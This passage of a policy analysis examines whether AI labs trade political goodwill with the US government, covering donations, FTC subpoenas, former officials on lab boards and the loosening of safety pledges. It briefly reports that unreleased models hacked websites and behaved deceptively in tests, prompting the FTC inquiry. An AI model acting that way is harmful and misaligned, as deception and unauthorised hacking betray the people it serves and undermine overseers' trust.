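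Google has paid in other ways. In September 2025 its subsidiary YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his account, and most of the money was to go toward a new White House ballroom. The next month, the White House listed Google among the ballroom's donors. The settlement ended a real legal dispute, so it wasn't simply a gift. But unlike most companies that are sued, Google had to consider how a plaintiff who runs the executive branch would react if it refused to settle.

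These sums are small next to what the labs have at stake. Suppose a new data center would earn $500 million a month, and a friendly official could get it open a month sooner. A $25 million gift would pay for itself if it raised the chance of this by five percentage points. A company could therefore find the gift worth making even if it thought the gift probably wouldn't work. This also makes donations weak evidence of coercion, because a company could decide to give without receiving a promise or a threat.

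Labs have also offered agencies their products for $1 or less. This flatters an administration that likes to announce savings, but it may be ordinary marketing. Altman praised Trump at a White House dinner for technology executives in September 2025, thanking him for being a "pro-business, pro-innovation president".

Officials may value silence on a disputed policy more than praise, but silence is almost impossible to measure. In January 2026 Amodei publicly attacked the decision to let Nvidia sell more powerful chips to China, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Other lab leaders were less outspoken, perhaps because they feared the president, agreed with him, or thought the subject didn't concern them.

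### Exchanges on the record

The clearest bargain over regulatory goodwill involved Nvidia, which designs most of the chips the labs use. In August 2025 it agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from selling its H20 chip to China in exchange for export licenses. Trump told reporters he had asked for 20 percent and the company had negotiated him down. In December he offered to allow sales of a better chip in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

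The deal makes the suspicions about labs more plausible, even though Nvidia isn't a lab. Export licenses are supposed to depend on national security, but the president treated one as something to sell. A lab executive who saw this could reasonably conclude that other permissions might be for sale too.

In its written advice to the White House on the AI Action Plan in March 2025, OpenAI suggested that companies get relief from state AI bills in exchange for voluntarily working with the federal government, including by giving it access to their models. Both parts of the proposal later happened to some extent, as OpenAI renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI and Trump issued his order against state laws. But OpenAI had been sharing models with the government since 2024, and there is no public evidence that officials accepted the proposal as a deal.

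In another open exchange, the United States agreed in May 2025 to let the Emirates import large numbers of advanced chips, and the Emirates promised to invest in American data centers at least as large as the ones they built at home. OpenAI gained from the agreement because its Emirati project needed the chips, but the Emirati government, not OpenAI, promised the investment.

The other supposed exchanges rest mainly on dates. Brockman gave his $25 million in September 2025 and Trump signed the order on state laws in December, but Trump had already called for a single federal standard in July. Brockman may have been rewarding a policy he already liked, or trying to make sure it survived, in which case the money could have mattered without changing the policy.

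The help Google received against the European Union is even harder to interpret. Trump threatened trade action on September 5, 2025, the day after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended the White House dinner. But the European Commission announced its fine against Google that same day, and Trump had been threatening countries over their treatment of American technology companies for months.

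Amodei has claimed there was a bargain. In an internal memo that The Information published in March 2026, he wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it hadn't donated to Trump or praised him, as OpenAI's leaders had. He soon apologized for the memo's tone. His opinion is worth something because he had dealt with the officials directly, but he was also angry and had no inside knowledge of why they acted.

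### Telling a bargain from shared interests

The labs and the administration both want data centers built quickly, and both OpenAI and Trump dislike having fifty sets of state AI rules. Evidence of a bargain would be a company giving up something it valued, changing its position after a threat, or being treated differently from a similar company that behaved differently.

Most of what the labs have offered required little sacrifice. They wanted the data centers anyway, and their donations were tiny compared with their spending on computing. Nvidia's 15 percent was a real concession. Among the labs, the best candidate for a real concession is OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to delay the public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

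In May 2023 Altman asked Congress to create an agency that would license powerful AI models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". No official is known to have threatened him between the two statements. The country had elected a president who disliked AI regulation, and Altman may have adjusted his position before anyone pressed him to. But OpenAI had also become a much larger business with more to lose from delays, and he may simply have changed his mind.

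In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that would suit it. Within a week Amodei published a long statement about how much the company and the administration agreed on, though he still defended its support for SB 53, a California law that makes large developers publish their safety plans. The criticism seems to have affected Anthropic's tone more than its policy positions.

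Musk's case involved an open threat. In June 2025, during an argument over a tax bill, Trump suggested canceling the federal contracts of Musk's companies. Musk responded within a week that he regretted some of his posts, but in July he attacked the bill again and announced a new political party. The government didn't carry out the threat, and the Pentagon signed its agreement with xAI that same month. The dispute also shows that goodwill can vanish quickly, even for someone who has spent more than $250 million on the president's side.

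Comparing similar companies is the strongest test when available. The Pentagon accepted wording on domestic surveillance from OpenAI within days of excluding Anthropic, which had asked for a limit on the same thing. This fits the theory that officials favored the friendlier company. But the two contracts weren't identical, and OpenAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes" while Anthropic had refused, so officials could say they were responding to the companies' conduct.

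OpenAI hasn't always got what it wanted. In November 2025 its finance chief suggested that the government might "backstop" the borrowing behind its data centers, meaning that taxpayers would cover some losses. Sacks answered the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI, and OpenAI said it hadn't been asking for one.

### The FTC investigates both companies

The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It has wide discretion over whom to investigate, so choosing not to investigate a company is among the more valuable favors the government can offer it.

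On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas issued before any lawsuit. In demands of more than 50 pages each, the agency asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The agency had begun the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

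The FTC had an obvious reason to investigate, since unreleased models had hacked websites and behaved deceptively in tests. The agency is supposed to look into companies that advertise a product as safe when they know it isn't.

The investigation of both companies is weak evidence that the government singled out Anthropic. OpenAI is close to an ideal comparison because it had similar safety problems but much better relations with the president. It got the same subpoena, which is evidence against a simple version of the bargain in which donations buy protection from investigators.

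On October 26 the FTC went further and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. According to a spokesperson cited in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026), people at other AI companies had also received such demands, but the agency named only Anthropic. Anthropic had published its stock prospectus the same day, and Curi thought the focus on the company appeared to confirm the prospectus's warning about disproportionate scrutiny.

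The FTC wasn't reacting to the prospectus, since Curi had reported eleven days earlier that the agency planned to make top AI executives testify. But the agency did choose when to send the demands and which company to name, and naming Anthropic on the day the company was trying to attract investors wasn't friendly. The agency hasn't disclosed how many OpenAI executives got the same letter, so it's unclear whether it treated Anthropic differently.

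Earlier inquiries don't show a consistent target either. In January 2024, under President Biden, the FTC ordered Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft to explain their AI partnerships. In September 2025, under Trump, it asked seven companies how their chatbots affected children and teenagers. Those seven, listed in Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025), include three of the four main labs but not Anthropic, perhaps because few children use Claude.

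An investigation can give officials leverage even if they never bring a case. It takes up lawyers' and executives' time, makes investors nervous and can stay open for years. Companies often end an investigation by signing a consent order, which typically lasts 20 years and can dictate how they run parts of their business. Anthropic told investors that this inquiry might lead to changes in how it designs its models. The FTC could therefore influence a lab's safety policy through consumer law, without new AI legislation.

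The agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the president's Super Intelligence Force. In November the Justice Department created a task force to coordinate its civil and criminal AI cases and to be its main link to that group, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). This may well make enforcement more competent, but it brings prosecutors closer to the officials who negotiate safety commitments with the labs.

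### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its positions on AI safety "could subject us to heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It listed investigations, selective use of the rules, and worse treatment in contracts and visa decisions for its staff, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company didn't name Trump or his administration, but Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), which summarizes Axios' reporting, calls the subtext clear.

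Visas would be an effective way for the government to pressure a company with many foreign researchers, because officials decide each application separately and courts rarely review refusals. No one has publicly shown that the government has done this to Anthropic.

Like the prospectus's other warnings, this one may be partly legal caution. Anthropic also gave a less political explanation for extra scrutiny, writing that regilators have used its disclosures as grounds to examine it more closely than "less transparent competitors" (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). A lab that publishes its models' bad behavior gives investigators more to ask about, whatever they think of its politics.

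Anthropic says it expects to keep making political contributions and arguing for regulation, even though it admits the rules it wants could slow its growth. If the government was offering goodwill in return for silence, Anthropic has turned the offer down in a document where false statements can bring lawsuits.

Anthropic may have doubted that the goodwill would last. Sunil (2026) reported on June 5, 2026, in *Anthropic-White House tensions ease, but AI firm still labeled a security 'risk'*, that the company's relations with the White House had improved. A week later the Commerce Department restricted its two newest models. In September Amodei had a private dinner with Trump and attended the president's meeting of AI executives, Lansing reported. That month Trump also mocked him online as a "perfect little angel", and the subpoena came in October. An unspoken bargain has no written terms,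 so a company can't complain that the other side broke it, and a sensible executive won't concede much to get it.

### Why an unspoken threat is hard to challenge

The Constitution forbids officials to use their regulatory power to punish speech, even indirectly. The leading recent case, *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), concerned an alleged bargain over regulatory goodwill. Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator, which was investigating insurance policies that the NRA, a gun-rights group, promoted to its members. The NRA alleged that she met executives of the insurer Lloyd's in February 2018, after a school shooting in Florida, and offered to overlook other violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups.

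The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA could sue. An official may criticize a group and urge companies to avoid it, but may not coerce them into doing so. Courts distinguish the two by asking whether the official's conduct, in context, could be "reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action". They consider the official's words and tone, the official's authority, how the listener understood the words, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

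The NRA's claim didn't require an explicit threat from Vullo, and the court made clear that an offer of leniency can be coercive too. That should help a lab whose regulator pressures it with strong hints. But the NRA could describe a particular meeting and what Vullo had said there. If a lab drops its support for a state law because it has watched what happened to Anthropic, the government has communicated nothing to that lab, so a judge has no conduct to examine.

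The people who know most about such pressure have the least reason to sue. The NRA sued Vullo because it was losing its insurers, but Lloyd's did not sue. A lab that keeps quiet to protect its licenses is both the company under pressure and the speaker who has given in, so suing would mean attacking the officials it was trying to please. Outsiders who wanted to hear the lab's views would struggle to establish standing. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court turned away social media users who blamed federal pressure for the removal of their posts, because they couldn't trace particular removals to particular officials.

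Even a lab that did sue would have to prove motive. An official can nearly always point to a legitimate reason for a slow permit or a new investigation, and the FTC has a better reason than most because there are real safety incidents to investigate. Motive is also harder to prove when officials say little about it. Anthropic won its retaliation claim in California largely because officials had put their hostility in writing. A federal judge who temporarily blocked an FTC demand against Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, in August 2025 relied partly on public remarks by Ferguson and his staff.

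Criminal law also does little to prevent unspoken bargains. To convict a politician of extortion over a campaign contribution, prosecutors must show that the politician explicitly promised to do something in return, under *McCormick v. United States* (1991). Without such a promise, a donor who gives money hoping for favorable treatment has broken no law, and neither has a politician who later does what the donor wanted.

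Winning on the law may not bring compensation. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the NRA's claim against Vullo after all, holding that she was immune from damages because the law hadn't been clear enough in 2018. The Supreme Court's ruling makes that defense harder for officials who now make the kind of offer she allegedly made, but it also gives them another reason to leave the offer unspoken.

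## Former national security officials on lab boards and councils

Several former senior national security officials now sit on the labs' boards and councils. At OpenAI, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA) joined a committee that can stop a model's release. At Anthropic, a foreign policy expert who has worked at the National Security Council and the State Department helps choose most of the directors. Neither can give a lab orders on the government's behalf. Such connections did not prevent Anthropic's exclusion in 2026, and there is no public evidence that a former official has changed a lab's decision to suit an agency.

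### Who sits where

Directors vote on a company's major decisions. Anthropic also has trustees, who elect and remove most of the directors but don't vote on those decisions themselves. Advisers have neither power, and hired staff answer to managers.

| Person | Government background | Position | Formal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the NSA, head of US Cyber Command | OpenAI director and safety committee member | Votes |
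| Paul Christiano | Adviser at CAISI, still serving when appointed | OpenAI Foundation director and safety committee member | Votes there, but only observes the company's board |
| Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff, first Trump term | Anthropic director | Votes |
| Richard Fontaine | National Security Council, State Department, Defense Policy Board | Anthropic trustee and council member | Helps elect and remove directors |
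| Patrick Shanahan | Acting secretary of defense, first Trump term | Anthropic council member | Advises |
| Dan Driscoll | Secretary of the Army, second Trump term | OpenAI senior counselor | Advises |
| Joel Meyer | Homeland Security, National Security Council | Anthropic's head of federal civilian work | Manages part of the business |

OpenAI appointed Nakasone to its board in June 2024, about four months after he left the NSA (OpenAI, 2024). The safety committee he joined could at first only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). By September 2026 it had the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models, according to the Ukrainian-language report *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). Nakasone's vote there could therefore matter a great deal, though the committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon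 University.

OpenAI has two boards, one for the nonprofit Foundation and one for the company the Foundation controls. Bret Taylor chairs both, and two banking executives joined both in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment work from 2017 to 2021, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 while still a senior technical adviser at CAISI, the government's testing center. The Foundation said he would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters in his government job, and from all model evaluations. This prevents him from evaluating a model and then voting on its release, but it also leaves CAISI, already short of money and leaders, without one of its most experienced evaluators for that work.

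Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's board. In October, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) listed four trustees: Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank; Neil Buddy Shah, a health executive; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair; and Stubbs, who belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on defense. A fifth seat was vacant.

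Chris Liddell joined Anthropic's board on February 13, 2026, two weeks before the president ordered agencies to drop the company. He had coordinated policy in Trump's first White House, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026), and before that he was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors. He is a former administration official but not a career national security official. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst "loops", concludes by elimination that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must have chosen him.

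The National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, which Anthropic formed in August 2025, has no authority over the company. Anthropic (2025) said the council would help find uses for AI in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis, and deepen partnerships with government. Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* lists eleven founding members from both parties. Along with Shanahan and Fontaine, they include a former deputy director of the CIA, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, and Jon Tester, who as a Democratic senator chaired the subcommittee that oversaw $800 billion of defense and intelligence spending. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* interprets the council as an attempt to secure a place in the national security market.

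Google and xAI have less visible ties to former national security officials. Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI had announced a similar council when Anthropic started its own, according to New India Abroad's *Anthropic forms national security advisory council to guide AI use in government*. In 2025, the board of Google's parent, Alphabet, included a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve but no former defense or intelligence chief. Google does much of its government business through a subsidiary, Google Public Sector, and in 2022 hired Karen Dahut from the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton to run it. xAI's parent, SpaceX, hired Terrence O'Shaughnessy, a retired general who had led US Northern Command. But SpaceX's most important tie to the government is Elon Musk, who spent about four months of 2025 running the administration's cost-cutting effort.

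### What directors and advisers owe the company

A director of a Delaware company owes the company duties of care and loyalty. Nakasone would breach his duty of loyalty if he voted for a military contract as a favor to old colleagues, but not if he voted for it because he thought it was good for OpenAI, even if 38 years in the military had shaped his idea of what was good.

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, which gives their directors more discretion. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that Anthropic's board may pursue stockholders' profits together with the company's stated public mission and the interests of people it affects. A director could defend selling to the Pentagon on the grounds that it protects Americans, or defend refusing on the grounds that mass surveillance would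 harm them. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025 that the company's directors would not consider stockholders' profits on safety and security questions. The law therefore leaves a lot to each director's judgment, which a career in government may well affect.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company created the Trust because the benefit-corporation form doesn't make directors directly accountable to anyone besides stockholders. Trustees hold no shares. They choose their own successors in consultation with the company, and the government has no say in the choice. But trustees may not be fully independent of Anthropic. Kahn reported that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Trust in August 2026 to become the company's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who hopes for a job like that has some reason to keep management happy.

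Advisers usually owe a company only what their contracts require, such as confidentiality, and they often have other employers. When Shanahan joined the council, he was also on the board of Leidos, a large defense contractor. Another member, former senator Roy Blunt, was on the board of the cybersecurity company Nightwing. If the Pentagon tells contractors to drop Anthropic, an adviser who is also on a contractor's board has obligations to both companies.

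### Ways a former official could carry influence

Former officials know who makes decisions in their old agencies and can often get a call returned. Federal law generally bars senior officials from lobbying their old department for at least a year after they leave, but it allows a good deal of advice behind the scenes. Someone who has run the Pentagon could tell a lab whether a threat sounds serious. In the bargaining test, this improves the lab's estimate of p, the probability that the government will act. They could also tell officials that the lab's refusal isn't a bluff.

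A director with a security clearance can receive classified information that other directors can't. Suppose officials say that a Chinese group is exploiting a flaw in a new model, but the evidence is secret. The other directors would have to decide how far to trust the one colleague who had seen it. That gives the cleared director influence over the model's release. Officials gain some influence too, because they decide what to show the director and can withdraw the clearance. The director's clearance may also save time when the company applies for its own, but the government would still have to vet the company.

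Former officials' habits of thought can also influence a lab, even if they have no contact with the government. A person who spent decades defending military networks may sincerely believe that the NSA should see a powerful hacking model before anyone else. If a director with this view persuades the board, the government gets what it wants without offering or threatening anything. This could change what the lab does, and outsiders would have trouble detecting it, but it isn't leverage in Emerson's sense because nobody has overcome any resistance.

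Some obligations to the government continue after an official leaves. Former intelligence officials must keep secrets for life. Retired career officers who draw military pay remain subject to military law, so the Pentagon can still discipline them. In January 2026 Hegseth began proceedings to reduce the retired rank and pay of Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy captain who had told troops in a video that they could refuse illegal orders. A federal judge blocked this in February, but a retired general on a lab's board might still hesitate to oppose the secretary publicly.

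People who hope to return to government have a different reason for caution, since a president is unlikely to appoint someone who has just helped a company defy the Pentagon. No public evidence suggests that any of the people named here has traded a lab's interests for a future post, but this is nearly impossible to test because a director who did so would be unlikely to disclose it.

### From the labs and their investors into government

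Several of the officials who now deal with the labs came from the AI industry or from firms that invest in it. Michael Kratsios, who directs White House science policy, was a managing director at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Scott Kupor, a deputy on the president's Super Intelligence Force, came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI and xAI. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser in 2025, kept his role at his investment firm. In November 2025, the *New York Times* counted at least 449 AI-related holdings among his investments. Sacks denied any conflict of interest, and the White House had given him ethics waivers.

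In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the reserve, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, its former research chief. In November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who was secretary of the Army when the executives were commissioned, for a new post helping its teams understand what security institutions need. There is no evidence that the commissions and Driscoll's hiring were connected, but it is easy to see why people worry about officials who regulate or buy from a likely future employer.

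These moves don't help all labs equally. Officials who arrive with friends in the industry also have rivals there, and a lab without an ally in the White House may face more pressure than it would from career civil servants. Sacks, for example, publicly attacked Anthropic while he was in office. Even having an ally doesn't always protect a company. Trump suggested canceling the contracts of Musk's companies just after Musk left government.

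Eric Schmidt chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, from 2016 to 2020, and was also an Alphabet director for most of that time. Google still gave up its work on the military's Project Maven in 2018, so having a director close to the Pentagon was evidently not enough to keep the company on the project.

### Evidence from lobbying, procurement and finance

Researchers have measured the value of government connections better in other industries. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) used disclosures from 1998 to 2008 to study lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator, and measured how the revenue each one brought in changed when that senator left office. The senator's departure does not change what a lobbyist knows about health policy or taxes, so a sudden fall in revenue should reflect the lost connection.

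Lobbyists' revenue fell by 24 percent, or $120,000 a year for a lobbyist who had been bringing in $500,000. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been more senior or had sat on more powerful committees. Clients were paying for access to a particular person, but they kept paying most of what they had paid before, which suggests that lobbyists also sell other things, including other contacts.

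This study measures what clients will pay, not whether they got the policy they wanted. It also concerns Congress and hired lobbyists, whereas a director like Nakasone has a board vote and legal duties, and may never contact his old agency. The idea that does apply to the labs is that a former official's access is worth most while the people they know are still in power.

*Politically Connected Boards of Directors and the Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2013) examines a situation closer to the labs'. It groups large American companies by their directors' political ties and compares their federal contracts before and after the 1994 election, when Republicans took both houses of Congress. Companies with Republican-connected boards gained contracts, and those with Democratic-connected boards lost them. The result held when the researchers controlled for industry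 and several company characteristics, though the companies might have differed in other ways. If the same thing happens in AI, a lab's ties to one administration could hurt it under the next.

Former officials can also bring the government's influence into a company. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) found that financial firms' measured risk fell after they hired people from their regulators. The new employees may have made the firms more cautious, or the firms may have already decided to take fewer risks and hired people who could help.

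The evidence is mixed on whether officials who expect to leave government favor their future employers. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed 336 Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers through 284 cases and found signs that future job prospects went along with tougher enforcement. Law firms may want a lawyer who has shown skill in court, while a company seeking patents would prefer a lenient examiner. A Pentagon official hoping to join an AI lab might treat it leniently, or might push hard for military use of AI to build a reputation the lab would pay for.

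None of this research covers frontier labs. There are too few labs, and their boards change too often, for anyone to repeat these study designs on them.

### The readings tested on Anthropic

Anthropic refused the any-lawful-use clause, although its council included a former acting defense secretary and ten other well-connected people, and one of its trustees had spent four years on the Defense Policy Board. Google and xAI had fewer such people in visible posts, and both accepted the clause. This is weak evidence against the suspicion that former officials make labs more likely to do what the government wants, since four companies are far too few to establish a pattern.

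Some evidence is consistent with former officials influencing the labs. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its usage limits for GenAI.mil soon after it formed the council. Advisers may have encouraged this, but the Pentagon's demand explains it equally well. OpenAI's record is also ambiguous. Its March 2026 contract terms left out the NSA, which OpenAI director Nakasone used to run. If he were trying to serve his old agency, he would presumably have wanted it included, but nobody outside the company knows what he argued for or whether the board discussed it.

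The opposite suspicion is that labs hire former officials to influence the government. Anthropic's council was supposed to deepen the company's government partnerships, so it is fair to judge it partly on that, and six months later the government cut the company off. We can't know whether the government would have treated Anthropic even worse without its advisers. But the Pentagon threatened its harshest measures and carried one out, so the advisers probably didn't prevent much.

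Amodei was already dealing directly with Michael and Hegseth, and the emails released in court show a fight over guardrails (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic*). Anthropic therefore didn't need a well-connected adviser to arrange a conversation.

Some of the connections were also to the wrong people. Several council members had served under Biden or worked for leading Democrats, and those from Trump's first term had been out of office for years. Anthropic had also hired Biden officials, including Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the government's AI safety institute. News reports in 2025 said such hires irritated the Trump administration. This is roughly what one would expect from the 1994 procurement results. Liddell's appointment may have been an attempt to repair relations, but he had been a director for only two weeks when the ban came and was one of six board members.

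In September a top Pentagon official reaffirmed Anthropic's exclusion despite comments by Commerce Secretary Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described an administration that wasn't entirely aligned on the company. If a friendly cabinet member couldn't change the Pentagon's position, a former senator probably couldn't either.

In October, 17 former officials asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear Anthropic's case, in support of the company. They included former director of national intelligence Avril Haines and former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) reports their argument that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", because no other appeals court can revisit it. Their procurement experience may carry weight with judges,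 but it is unlikely to impress Hegseth, since the most prominent signers served Democratic presidents.

The simplest explanation is that labs appoint these people for their expertise, and it holds up fairly well. Two members of Anthropic's council, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby, had run the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic had been working with that agency on nuclear risks since 2024, when Hruby was in charge of it, and could clearly use their knowledge. Christiano is a better example, because a company looking only for political cover would have chosen someone whose views were less awkward for it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at 15 percent within three years and said he hoped to help the safety committee reduce it. He also wrote that he was not endorsing OpenAI's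 practices by joining.

But expertise and access are hard to separate. Tester's main expertise is in how Congress funds defense, which is useful to a lab mainly because the lab wants some of that funding. Driscoll may provide a better test than Anthropic's council did, because he comes from the current administration and many of the people he worked with are still at the Pentagon. But OpenAI was on good terms with the department before he arrived, so it will be difficult to tell what difference he makes.

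## Changes in safety policies and research priorities

Since the start of 2024, three labs have dropped major public commitments. OpenAI ended its ban on military use, and Google ended its pledge not to build weapons. Both changes made Pentagon work easier, though no public evidence shows that officials demanded them. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training, which seems to have had little to do with its Pentagon dispute. The government has put more direct pressure on how models discuss politics, through rules on which models agencies may buy. Outsiders know much less about whether the government has changed what the labs study.

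### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new policy banned users from harming themselves or others and still listed developing or using weapons as an example, but it no longer mentioned the military. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) revealed the deletion, which OpenAI hadn't announced.

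OpenAI first said it wanted a clearer and more readable policy. It then added that it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as developing cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A spokesperson quoted by Verdict said OpenAI was already working with DARPA and that it wasn't clear whether the old policy allowed this.

The DARPA explanation is more convincing than the readability one because "military and warfare" was already very clear. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the new policy emphasized "flexibility and compliance with the law". Two years later, the Pentagon's any-lawful-use clause took the same approach much further.

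The Pentagon's interest must have mattered, because a company that bans military customers loses no sales unless a military wants to buy. But OpenAI had no large defense contract to lose in January 2024, so any leverage the government had came from the prospect of future work. Microsoft also had reasons to want the ban gone, because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, resold its software and was a major defense contractor.

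OpenAI may not have given up much by dropping its ban on military use. In 2023 it wouldn't tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and military staff already seemed to be using ChatGPT for paperwork. The part of the policy it kept was flexible too, since in December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on defenses against drones.

### Google's weapons pledge

Google adopted its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven. The principles ruled out weapons and other technology meant mainly to injure people, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed these exclusions on February 4, 2025, and news outlets such as the Jersey Evening Post (2025) reported that it had dropped its weapons pledge.

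In its announcement, *Responsible AI*, Google promises to follow "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to weigh whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. Under the old principles, Google's managers had to refuse a weapons project however useful it was. They can now approve one if they think the benefits are large enough. Google also says it will consider whether a customer needs custom research or just a widely available product. A military office that wants ordinary Gemini subscriptions should get less scrutiny than one that wants a targeting system.

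Google's James Manyika and Demis Hassabis cited global competition over AI to explain the change. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security. A year later, Google (2026) said more blandly that the change reflected its latest understanding of AI's opportunities and risks.

Competition explains Google's policy change, though the new administration might explain its timing, 15 days after President Trump took office. OpenAI had dropped its own ban a year before Google did, under President Biden. Meta and Anthropic had both opened their models to US defense agencies in November 2024, and Google itself had been selling cloud services to the Pentagon since 2022.

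Competition and government influence are hard to separate here because the companies were competing partly for government contracts. If Google could see its rivals winning work that the pledge made harder for it to take on, it had a reason to drop the pledge even without a request from the Pentagon.

Google tightened other safety rules on the same day, so a lab can evidently relax its limits on military customers without relaxing its rules on catastrophic accidents. Google updated its Frontier Safety Framework, which covers severe risks from its most capable models. The update recommended stronger protection against theft, added a procedure for preventing misuse, and addressed the risk that a model might deliberately undermine human control.

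### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company had "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on February 24, removed this commitment. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company confirmed that it would no longer promise to pause or to delay releases.

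The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It requires a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet.

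Anthropic gave three main reasons for the revision. The first was that the capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, especially in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. The second reason was "an anti-regulatory political climate", and the third was that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. In the statement relayed by Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition".

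It was probably a coincidence that the announcement came on the day Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. The company published the policy with a roadmap and a first risk report, which it can't have prepared that day. The Pentagon's known demand was about how the military could use Claude, and dropping the pause did nothing to meet it. Two days later Anthropic refused that demand, at the risk of losing billions of dollars in revenue.

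Competition fits the evidence better. Earlier versions of the policy had warned that Anthropic might relax its safeguards if a rival moved ahead without similar ones. The *Wall Street Journal* attributed the change to competitive pressure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz considered that explanation oversimplified but not wrong. He also reported that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its word.

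The government contributed to Anthropic's decision by not regulating. A law requiring every lab to pause under the same conditions would have removed much of the disadvantage of pausing. But Congress's failure to pass one isn't leverage over Anthropic, because nobody used a threat or an offer to change the company's decision.

The policy also describes how labs may come to depend more on the government. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. A lab that takes the threat seriously would need help that only the government can provide, and selling more subscriptions wouldn't reduce that need.

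### The neutrality order

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It tells agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily see them.

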